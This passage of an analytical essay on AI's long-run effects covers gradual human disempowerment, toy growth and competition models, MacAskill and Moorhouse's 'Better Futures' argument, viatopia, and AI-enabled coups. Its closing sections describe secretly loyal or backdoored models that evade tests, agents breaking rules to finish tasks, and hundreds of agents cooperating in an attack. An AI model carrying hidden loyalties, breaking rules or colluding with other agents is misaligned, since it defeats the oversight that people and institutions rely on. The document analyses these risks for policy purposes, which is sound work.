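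Owning wealth might not be enough to keep influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the landowners could have built factories too, and a good AI adviser would presumably have told them to, so this example is weaker evidence against strategy-stealing than it seems.

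Christiano himself lists many ways in which the assumption could fail, including these:

- **Some goals are easier to pursue.** It is easier to build AI systems and institutions for a goal that one can check, such as profit, than for one like a good society.
- **People have to survive.** They need food, clean air and safety, and they may have to stay alive to work out what they want. An automated company has none of these needs.
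- **Persuasion.** AI could talk people out of their values, and some values are easier to argue for than others.
- **Threats.** Someone who minds destruction less can gain by threatening it.
- **Coordination.** Groups with simple goals may find it easier to work together.
- **Impatience.** People who care less about the distant future will save less and own less of it.

In the comments on the post, Christiano added that some people might hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Obedience doesn't solve most of these problems and can add to them, because an obedient AI also carries out its owner's mistakes. If the owner insists on understanding every step, the AI can't copy a strategy that is too complicated to explain.

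Threats are a problem because the proof about Hex assumes that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose a generous group and a selfish group are equally strong. The generous group values its own victory at 100, the selfish group's victory at 70 and a catastrophe that destroys everything at zero. The selfish group values its own victory at 100 and any other outcome at zero. Either group can launch an attack that has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing the catastrophe. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning.

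The selfish group will attack if it gets the chance, because attacking is worth 60 to it and waiting is worth 50. If the generous group moves first, it can also attack, which is worth 60 to it, but surrendering and letting the selfish group win is worth 70. Waiting to be attacked is worth only 42, so it surrenders. If it valued a selfish victory at less than 60, it would attack first, and the world would face a 40% chance of ruin.

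### What a small handicap costs

People who want to stay in charge may have to accept slower growth. Suppose that owners who keep humans in charge of their companies start with 90% of all wealth and grow 27% a year, while owners who leave everything to AI start with 10% and grow 30%. After *t* years, the first group's share is

0.9 × 1.27^*t* / (0.9 × 1.27^*t* + 0.1 × 1.30^*t*).

This gives about 85% after 20 years and 47% after 100. The table shows how much the result depends on the size of the handicap. All the growth rates are invented.

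| Growth with humans in charge | Growth without | Share after 20 years | Share after 100 years | Years until the share falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.7% | 30% | 90% | 88% | 951 |
| 27% | 30% | 85% | 47% | 94 |
| 20% | 30% | 64% | 0.3% | 27 |

In the middle row, the owners who keep humans in charge would be about 24 billion times richer after a century, but they would own a shrinking share of anything in fixed supply. If land went to each group in proportion to its wealth, their share of it would fall from 90% to 47% over that century, and to 8% after another.

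No economy on one planet could grow 24-billion-fold in a century. Slower growth gives people more time. If both rates were a tenth as high, 2.7% and 3%, the share would take about 750 years to fall to half. So a modest handicap that could be harmless in an ordinary economy could be decisive if AI made growth ten times as fast.

The handicap could shrink if owners learn which few decisions need a person. It could also grow as AI gets faster, because an approval that takes a day puts an owner further behind when rivals act within seconds.

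The owners in the first group could also avoid the handicap by letting AI run everything for 50 years and then taking control back. Christiano's argument suggests they would keep their 90%. But for those 50 years they would be relying completely on alignment, and on a legal system that still enforced their claims at the end. People can copy the winning strategy if they are willing to stop running things themselves, but it isn't clear that they could take control back afterwards. This is the main point on which Christiano's argument and Kulveit and colleagues' argument disagree.

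### Competition over millions of years

Even the 951 years in the first row of the table is short compared with how long civilisation might last, especially if it spreads to other stars. Over millions of years, a tiny handicap could become decisive. Nick Bostrom's paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways unlimited competition could destroy what people value. In one, minds keep replacing parts of themselves with more efficient ones until nobody conscious is left. In the other, beings remain conscious but do nothing except work, because play, humour and art no longer help anyone compete.

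Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what such competition would do to space colonists. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In his model, colonists land in a new star system, build up its resources and launch ships, or "seeds", to others. Let *x* be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, *T* the time from one generation to the next, and *G* the average number of new colonies that each colony's seeds found. If *G* were above 1 at the very front of the expansion, some colonists could launch their seeds a little sooner, accept fewer survivors and pull ahead. In the long run the front therefore belongs to whoever achieves

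the highest *x*/*T* for which *G* is at least 1.

A colony at the front of the colonisation wave leaves one successor on average and puts all its other resources into speed, so it has nothing to spare for a good life. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and moves on. Colonists who fell behind but kept the front's values would hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation.

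This depends on the strong assumptions that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies are free to act on them, and that nobody can enforce property rights over empty star systems. Hanson listed property rights and slower waves of colonists with other values among the things his analysis neglected.

Carl Shulman, who also studies the long-run future, has argued that good values would hardly be a handicap in such a race. He imagines two civilisations that start spreading at the same time, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that only wants to expand. The first can send out robotic probes as fast as its rival's and add an instruction to start creating good lives once there is nothing left to race for. That instruction might make up a billionth of a probe's data and slow it by a trillionth. By the time the rival's probes have travelled 10 billion light years, the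 first civilisation's would be only a hundredth of a light year behind.

Two further points support Shulman. The universe is expanding, so probes can reach only a limited number of galaxies, and there is never enough time for a trillionth to add up to much. Probes can also keep several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their values needn't mutate as genes do.

His plan requires the happy civilisation to behave exactly like its rival for billions of years before it enjoys anything. It also needs to be able to defend the systems it has settled, or it will have to keep spending on weapons. And if the probes can suffer, the race could do a great deal of harm before the good life began. Still, his argument is convincing on the narrow question of speed. A handicap of a trillionth is far smaller than one of three percentage points a year. The two differ because probes can put off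 the good life, while people alive this century want to live well and have a say now. The more urgent danger is therefore that competition on Earth decides which values anyone sends into space.

Bostrom thought that in some circumstances only a single worldwide authority could stop such competition. That would bring back the danger of rule by one company or state. Competition would also become much weaker if rival powers made an enforceable agreement, or if defence became so much easier than attack that slow-growing groups could keep what they had.

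### What the evidence on jobs and delegation shows

The best early evidence that AI is replacing workers concerns young people. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same jobs. The falls were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

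In a 2025 study of Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 1%. Both studies could be right, because a company can stop hiring beginners long before it cuts anyone's pay. The American decline could also have other causes, such as technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic.

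Delegation to AI has grown quickly. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that in 77% of the business use of Claude it sampled, businesses handed tasks over to the model instead of working through them with it. Among ordinary users, the share of conversations in which people simply delegated a task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. These figures cover Anthropic's customers, who are probably keener on AI than most people.

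Handing tasks to AI is very different from handing it decisions. Anthropic says it intends to keep people overseeing the design of its frontier models, which puts it among the slower-growing owners in the example above. That commitment will become harder to keep if a rival shows that oversight is slowing Anthropic down.

None of this settles whether people will lose influence. Rising wages wouldn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because they expect that wages could rise before they collapse. Job losses wouldn't prove them right either, because people who don't work can still have influence. Pensioners, for example, are among the most powerful groups of voters in rich democracies. But they live in countries that still need other people to work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work was needed.

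A lasting fall in labour's share of output to well below 60% would be more informative, as would a government getting most of its revenue from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues also want to track AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. Statistics offices could start measuring some of these now, although it will often be hard to tell whether a manager made a decision or merely approved one made by AI.

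### Remedies, and whether competing states could adopt them

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest many partial measures, some of which would put a country that acted alone at a much greater disadvantage than others.

| Measure | Cost to a country that adopts it alone |
|---|---|
| Measuring how much influence people still have | Almost none |
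| Faster and more representative democratic processes | Little, and better government could help the country compete |
| AI delegates that argue and bargain for individual citizens | Moderate, mostly for computing power |
| Requiring laws and official decisions that people can understand | Some speed |
| Human approval of critical decisions | More speed, especially in finance and war |
| Limits on AI owning property or trading | Lost investment |
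| High taxes on AI revenue | Lost investment, and companies may move |

Competing states can adopt the measures near the top without waiting for anyone else. These measures help people use their influence, but they don't give companies or governments a reason to need people. Drago and Laine also want developers to build AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. This is compatible with competition as long as a person with AI does better work than AI alone, but after that someone would have to pay for it.

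The measures near the bottom are more effective but also cost more. In the main growth example, a yearly tax of 2.3% on the wealth of the fully automated owners would cut their growth from 30% to 27% and stop their share of total wealth from rising. The other owners start with 90% of the wealth and could presumably get such a tax passed then. After a century without it, they would have less than half and might not be able to. But if only one country charged the tax, its automated companies would have good reason to move abroad, and those that stayed would grow more slowly than their foreign rivals.

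Kulveit and colleagues therefore think strong measures need international coordination, because otherwise the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. A tax agreement would be easier to enforce if inspectors were already counting AI chips, since a company can't move a data centre as quickly as it can move its registered office. But an agreement to preserve human influence would have to cover much more than a treaty on dangerous AI research, including how each country runs its economy, courts and army. Authoritarian governments have little reason to promise to keep listening to their people.

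States may have more freedom than this suggests, because a country with a slow economy usually survives, while a company that can't match its rivals' costs goes bankrupt. If two equal countries grew at 27% and 30% a year, the faster one would be about ten times as large after a century. Many countries today keep their own laws and elections despite having neighbours whose economies are more than ten times larger. Nuclear weapons, alliances and the difficulty of conquest protect them. A democracy that accepted slower growth to keep people in charge could last a long time under the same protections, provided that AI didn't make conquest easy.

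## What a good long-run future needs beyond survival

Even if people keep control of their governments and their AI, they could still waste most of what AI makes possible, for example by mistreating new kinds of minds or by letting whoever arrives first claim everything in space. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue in "Better Futures" that failures like these could be a far greater loss than extinction. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of very advanced AI, published the series of essays in August 2025.

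### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes two ways to improve the long-run future, surviving and flourishing. Surviving means avoiding catastrophes, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, that he treats as leaving the future worth about zero. Flourishing is how good the future is if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance of surviving and *F* is that fraction.

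MacAskill's own views are close to an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%, which give an expected value of 8%. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Leaving survival at 80% and making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. The ratio between the two gains is

*S*/(1 − *S*) × (1 − *F*)/*F*,

which is 4 × 9 with these numbers. The first two rows below are MacAskill's examples, and the others apply the same formula.

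| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | 45 points | 9 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 points | 25 points | 1 |

The ratio is above one whenever *S* is larger than *F*, so the result depends mostly on *F* being low. Even someone who thinks humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving gets a ratio of 9 if *F* is 10%.

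An *F* of 10% has a counterintuitive implication because of how MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value. Getting a future worth 10% of the best one for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who would turn down that gamble values the certain future at more than 10%. Some reluctance to gamble comes from concern for people alive now, whom extinction would kill. MacAskill accepts that duties to them generally favour work on survival, but his comparison covers only long-term consequences.

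The ratio also compares the sizes of the two problems without accounting for how much anyone can do about either. Closing 0.028% of the gap in flourishing would do as much good as closing 1% of the gap in survival, but nobody knows whether the same effort could achieve even that. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are about equally important.

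Other considerations favour flourishing. A world that barely avoids catastrophe is probably badly run, so its future may be worth less than average. If humans died out, another species might also settle space. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. If such successors would be as good as people on average, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. These are guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, so they deserve little weight.

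### Why the target may be narrow

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this future could miss most of the value within reach.

One reason survival may not be enough is how large the future could be. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

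A good future also depends on how people treat digital minds, which could vastly outnumber humans. It isn't obvious which approach is safe. If AI systems can suffer and their owners are allowed to treat them however they like, most minds could have much worse lives than necessary. If the systems get full voting rights instead, they could soon outvote humanity, which would be a disaster on any view that gives human values special importance.

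People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Pleasure, achievement and getting what one wants mostly go together today, because health and money help with all of them. Future technology could separate them by creating beings who feel constant bliss but have no friends and know nothing. That would be close to ideal on some moral views and a nearly complete waste on others.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that these factors may multiply. In a toy model with five factors, each gets a random score between zero and one, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth 0.05, although its average score is 0.81. The best one in a thousand futures are worth at least 0.48. The average future is worth about 0.03, which is about 6.5% of what was feasible.

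If we add the scores instead of multiplying them, the average future achieves about 58% of what was feasible. With an 80% chance of survival, MacAskill's ratio would then be about 3 instead of 57. Multiplying makes sense for some flaws, since chronic pain can spoil an otherwise excellent life. It is less convincing when it implies that a happy civilisation is nearly worthless because it did not settle other galaxies.

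A view on which value always grows with resources also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will reject this implication. The natural alternative is that value levels off as the future gets larger. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views of this kind still make a great future hard to reach. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is too small to come near it. If good and bad things have separate limits, even rare cruelty still counts heavily once there is so much good that more hardly counts. A great future is easy to reach only on views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find those views implausible. A reader who finds them less implausible than the 0.001% gamble has no reason to accept an *F* of 10%.

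### Agreement and trade

People often hit narrow targets by aiming at them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether future people will aim at a near-best future and describes two ways they might reach one.

People might converge, meaning that most of those with power come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. AI advisers could help by settling factual disputes, which cause much of today's moral disagreement. Great wealth could help too, because people who already have everything they want for themselves may spend the rest on others.

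Neither argument is very strong. People can choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now with human advisers. The world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or only 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Today's widespread agreement that health and prosperity are good is weak evidence that moral views will converge, because these things are useful for almost any goal. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people ignore it. If there isn't, nothing obvious would lead people with different starting points to exactly the same view.

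Trade between people who still disagree is the more promising hope. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia near home, while a minority wants to fill the universe with as many happy lives as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, so each group would get nearly everything it wanted. People can also share resources, for example by creating minds that are both very happy and very wise.

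Trade helps much less when several groups want every galaxy for incompatible purposes. If each group thinks the others' uses are worthless, any galaxy one group gains is a complete loss to the rest. What the group with the right values can achieve then depends on how much it owns initially. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 had the right altruistic values, they would make up about 1% of everyone whose wants grow without limit. Still, thinking about trade and convergence made MacAskill more optimistic. In an earlier book he put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5–10%.

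### What competition, threats and lock-in do to these hopes

Convergence helps only if people are free to act on what they have learned. If companies and states must do whatever keeps them competitive, everyone could agree on what would be best and still not do it. Competition also hurts trade, because groups that must use all their resources to keep up have nothing left to exchange. Convergence and trade also take time, and companies racing to build superintelligence may make the main decisions before people have thought about them.

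Threats are the greatest danger to trade between people with different values. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture them unless he pays her. Suppose that 1% of all resources go into carrying out such threats, and that a unit of suffering counts 100 times as much as a unit of happiness. If the other 99% produces 99 units of good, the threats produce 100 units of harm, so the future is slightly worse than nothing. Even if Bob always pays, people who care about others lose resources to those who don't. The problem would be smaller if most people converged on the same values, but the few who didn't could still make threats.

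Lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change once reached, could end both hopes early. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a dominant country or company might cause it. Its ruler trains an AGI to enforce a fixed constitution and gives it control over the army and police. Copies in many places protect the AGI from destruction, and engineers periodically reload the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. If the regime can also design new citizens to approve of it, it no longer needs to watch them.

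Under such a regime, people who came to hold better values couldn't act on them, and those without power would have nothing to offer in a trade. A democracy could cause a milder version of this problem by permanently banning things that only a minority values. MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value, mostly through causes other than extinction and AI takeover. The figure is hard to defend, but his reasoning is plausible, since AI could remove two limits every dictator has faced so far, mortality and unreliable subordinates.

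### Viatopia and what it would ask of companies

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes a goal for people who don't know what the best future looks like. A viatopia is an intermediate state of society from which people can steer towards a near-best future. Aiming for a viatopia differs from aiming for a utopia, which past thinkers have usually got badly wrong. It also differs from solving the most urgent problems one by one, which gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

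Forethought provisionally lists what a viatopia might include, and warns that without any positive vision the world may get whatever markets and rivalry between states produce. Most of the list has consequences for companies, though it isn't addressed to them. The last column of the table below combines the list with proposals from Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) and lessons from the earlier cases.

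| What a viatopia might need | What companies gain by providing it | What it would ask of them now |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance and scientific knowledge | A lot, because customers pay for both | Little that they don't already do |
| Very low risk of catastrophe | Some, but most of the harm would fall on others | Limits on speed, and tests before internal use |
| Ability to avoid destructive competition | Little unless rivals also take part | Evaluators who can confirm what each company is doing |
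| People who reflect on their values | Little, because many users like to hear that they are right | Assistants that raise good arguments against the user's view |
| Many futures still open | Little for the leader, who gains most from a permanent win | No permanent claims to power or resources |

Claims to resources in space are a nearer concern than they sound, because SpaceX now builds both rockets and AI models. The sun emits roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a company that captured much of it could outgrow every rival without attacking anyone. American policy is very permissive about private extraction in space. Forethought suggests delaying large claims or requiring international approval for them.

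Governments and companies could also put expiry dates on new institutions. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent terms started after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. Other countries joined partly because they knew the first terms were temporary. A law on the rights of AI systems could also have an expiry date, because nobody yet knows what it should say.

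Viatopia's main difficulty is that it has to be both open and stable. Forethought wants viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn and better arguments to win over time. Somebody must decide which institutions deserve that protection and which arguments are better. A society that got those decisions wrong could be stuck with the mistake, which viatopia is supposed to prevent.

### Defence without a central planner

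Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather change which technologies people build than give anyone more control. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he called this "d/acc", where the "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralised", among other words. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. If defence is easy, small groups can remain independent without a powerful protector. Falling behind in AI is also less frightening, which would weaken one of the main reasons to race.

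MacAskill notes that strong defences could preserve a balance of power indefinitely, but they would protect a dictatorship from its neighbours just as well as they would protect a democracy. Companies also have too little reason to build defences that mostly protect other people, so governments may have to pay for much of this work. Buterin does not rely on defence alone. In 2025 he discussed giving the world a way to cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

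Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, shares much of this outlook. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he distinguishes control, such as restricting access to models, from distribution, such as giving many people access. Either can prevent one disaster but make another more likely. He worries about measures that reduce competition among AI providers, and wants safety rules to target specific, measurable risks. He also thinks a pause could entrench the leading AI companies, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that already had the bomb. If a pause let companies keep selling existing models, they might compete even harder for customers while it lasted.

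Barak works for one of the leading companies, but these arguments don't obviously favour it, since his employer is among the companies a pause might entrench. He also doesn't reject pauses, and he wants researchers to work out how to verify one.

How much distribution is safe depends on the danger. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes flaws easy to fix and gives even a small hospital a round-the-clock security team. Attackers may still benefit first. He is less sure about biological weapons, because a defender can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update. He sees a model's refusal to help with such weapons as a way to gain time for better defences.

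Barak's optimism also rests on how current models misbehave. They may break rules to finish a task, but he sees no sign that they secretly pursue unrelated goals, so he thinks developers can use AI to monitor AI. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports him, since the agents' apparent motive was tied to their test. But hundreds of them cooperated, which is a reason to worry about relying on one AI to report another.

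Robin Hanson distrusts global coordination, even though his model of space colonists shows how destructive competition could become. When a country or company decays today, others can overtake it and people can learn from the comparison. If a world government decayed, there would be no competitor to overtake it or compare it with. Hanson has also warned that such a government might forbid people to settle other stars because it couldn't control distant colonies. His argument is strong against a permanent government with general powers, but much weaker against a treaty that covers only frontier AI and expires unless its members renew it.

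### How a small group could seize power

Competition between developers matters partly because advanced AI tends to concentrate power. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* points out that whoever could spend the most on running AI would have more thinking power than anyone else. Even if everyone had the same model, a company with a million chips could run far more copies than a person with one.

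*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways in which AI could help a small group take over a country, which Forethought summarises:

- **Loyalty to one person.** A leader has the army's or government's AI obey him personally instead of the institution and the law. He then no longer needs thousands of people to go along with a coup.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone involved in building a model trains it to serve them in ways that tests don't detect. Other institutions adopt the model without knowing whom it really obeys.
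- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before others can respond.

Some safety measures make exclusive access more likely. When a company keeps a dangerous model from the public but lets its own staff use it, the gap between insiders and everyone else grows. Barak argues that internal and military uses are among the riskiest, because failures there can go unnoticed. Outside evaluators can reduce this danger if they can examine internal models and publish what they find.

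The remedies include requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting what even senior executives can do with a model, and having several branches of government oversee military AI. Barak doubts that refusals would be enough, because an AI in a classified facility may not detect that its task is part of a coup, and armies will want systems that reliably follow orders. He would give legislators, courts and journalists strong AI of their own so that they can monitor the government.

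Buying military AI from several companies also helps. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having built in a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that someone secretly controls all of the army's AI. With three independent suppliers of equal size, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%, but the chance that two or more are, which would compromise most of the army's AI, is only 0.7%. This protection disappears if one person can corrupt all three suppliers, or if the companies train their models on each other's outputs and copy the hidden loyalty.

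### One project, several companies or wide access

Fewer developers usually means less reckless racing, at least in the models described earlier, but it also leaves fewer people to resist whoever wins. How to weigh these dangers depends on how bad rule by a small group would be. Suppose that a single project has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI and, if it doesn't, a 60% chance of leaving a small group in charge. Several competing companies have a 40% chance of losing control and otherwise only a 20% chance of ending in rule by a few. If a plural world is worth 1, loss of control is worth zero and rule by a few is worth *v*, the two arrangements are worth

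0.8 × (0.4 + 0.6*v*) for one project, and

0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) for several companies.

The single project is better only if *v* is above about 0.44. If a binding rule cut the companies' risk of losing control from 40% to 25%, that threshold would rise to about 0.85. These probabilities are invented, but they show why survival alone is a poor guide. The single project is always more likely to avoid losing control, yet it is the worse choice over much of the range of *v*.

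Whether *v* is high depends on whether those in power would converge on the right values. Some readers of drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a dictator would probably discover the right values and act on them. If so, *v* might be close to 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, and a small ruling group would also have few others to trade with. For anyone who shares their doubts, *v* is low and the case for having several companies is strong.

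| | One project | Several regulated companies | Wide access to the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No race inside the project, but a flaw that it misses could be in every system | Rules can slow the race, if they also cover foreign rivals | Many people can build defences, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after publishing its weights |
| Pluralism | Weak, unless many countries share control | Better, though a few executives still have great power | Best at first, but owners of the most computing power may pull ahead |
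| Correcting mistakes | One decision can stop everything, but outsiders have little to compare it with | Regulators, rivals and customers can all expose faults | People can resist a bad government more easily, but they can't undo a release |

A government can choose different arrangements for different models. Wide access makes sense where defenders can keep up with attackers, as Barak expects in cybersecurity, but much less sense for a model that can help design a pandemic. For the most capable systems, having several companies under a binding rule looks best across these three measures, provided the rule works. If it fails and the companies race anyway, the world could lose both safety and pluralism, and a shared international project would become more attractive.

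If a single AI project takes the lead, Forethought favours dividing power over it, for example among several companies in one country or among a group of democracies. The members could make the arrangement expire after a few years, as Intelsat's first agreements did. But by then the project might control AI strong enough to let it ignore the deadline, so the members would need to be able to withhold something the project depends on. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have such leverage now, because they make chips and chipmaking machines that an AI project can't quickly replace. They would lose it once the project's AI could build its own factories, so they would have to secure a real share of control before then.
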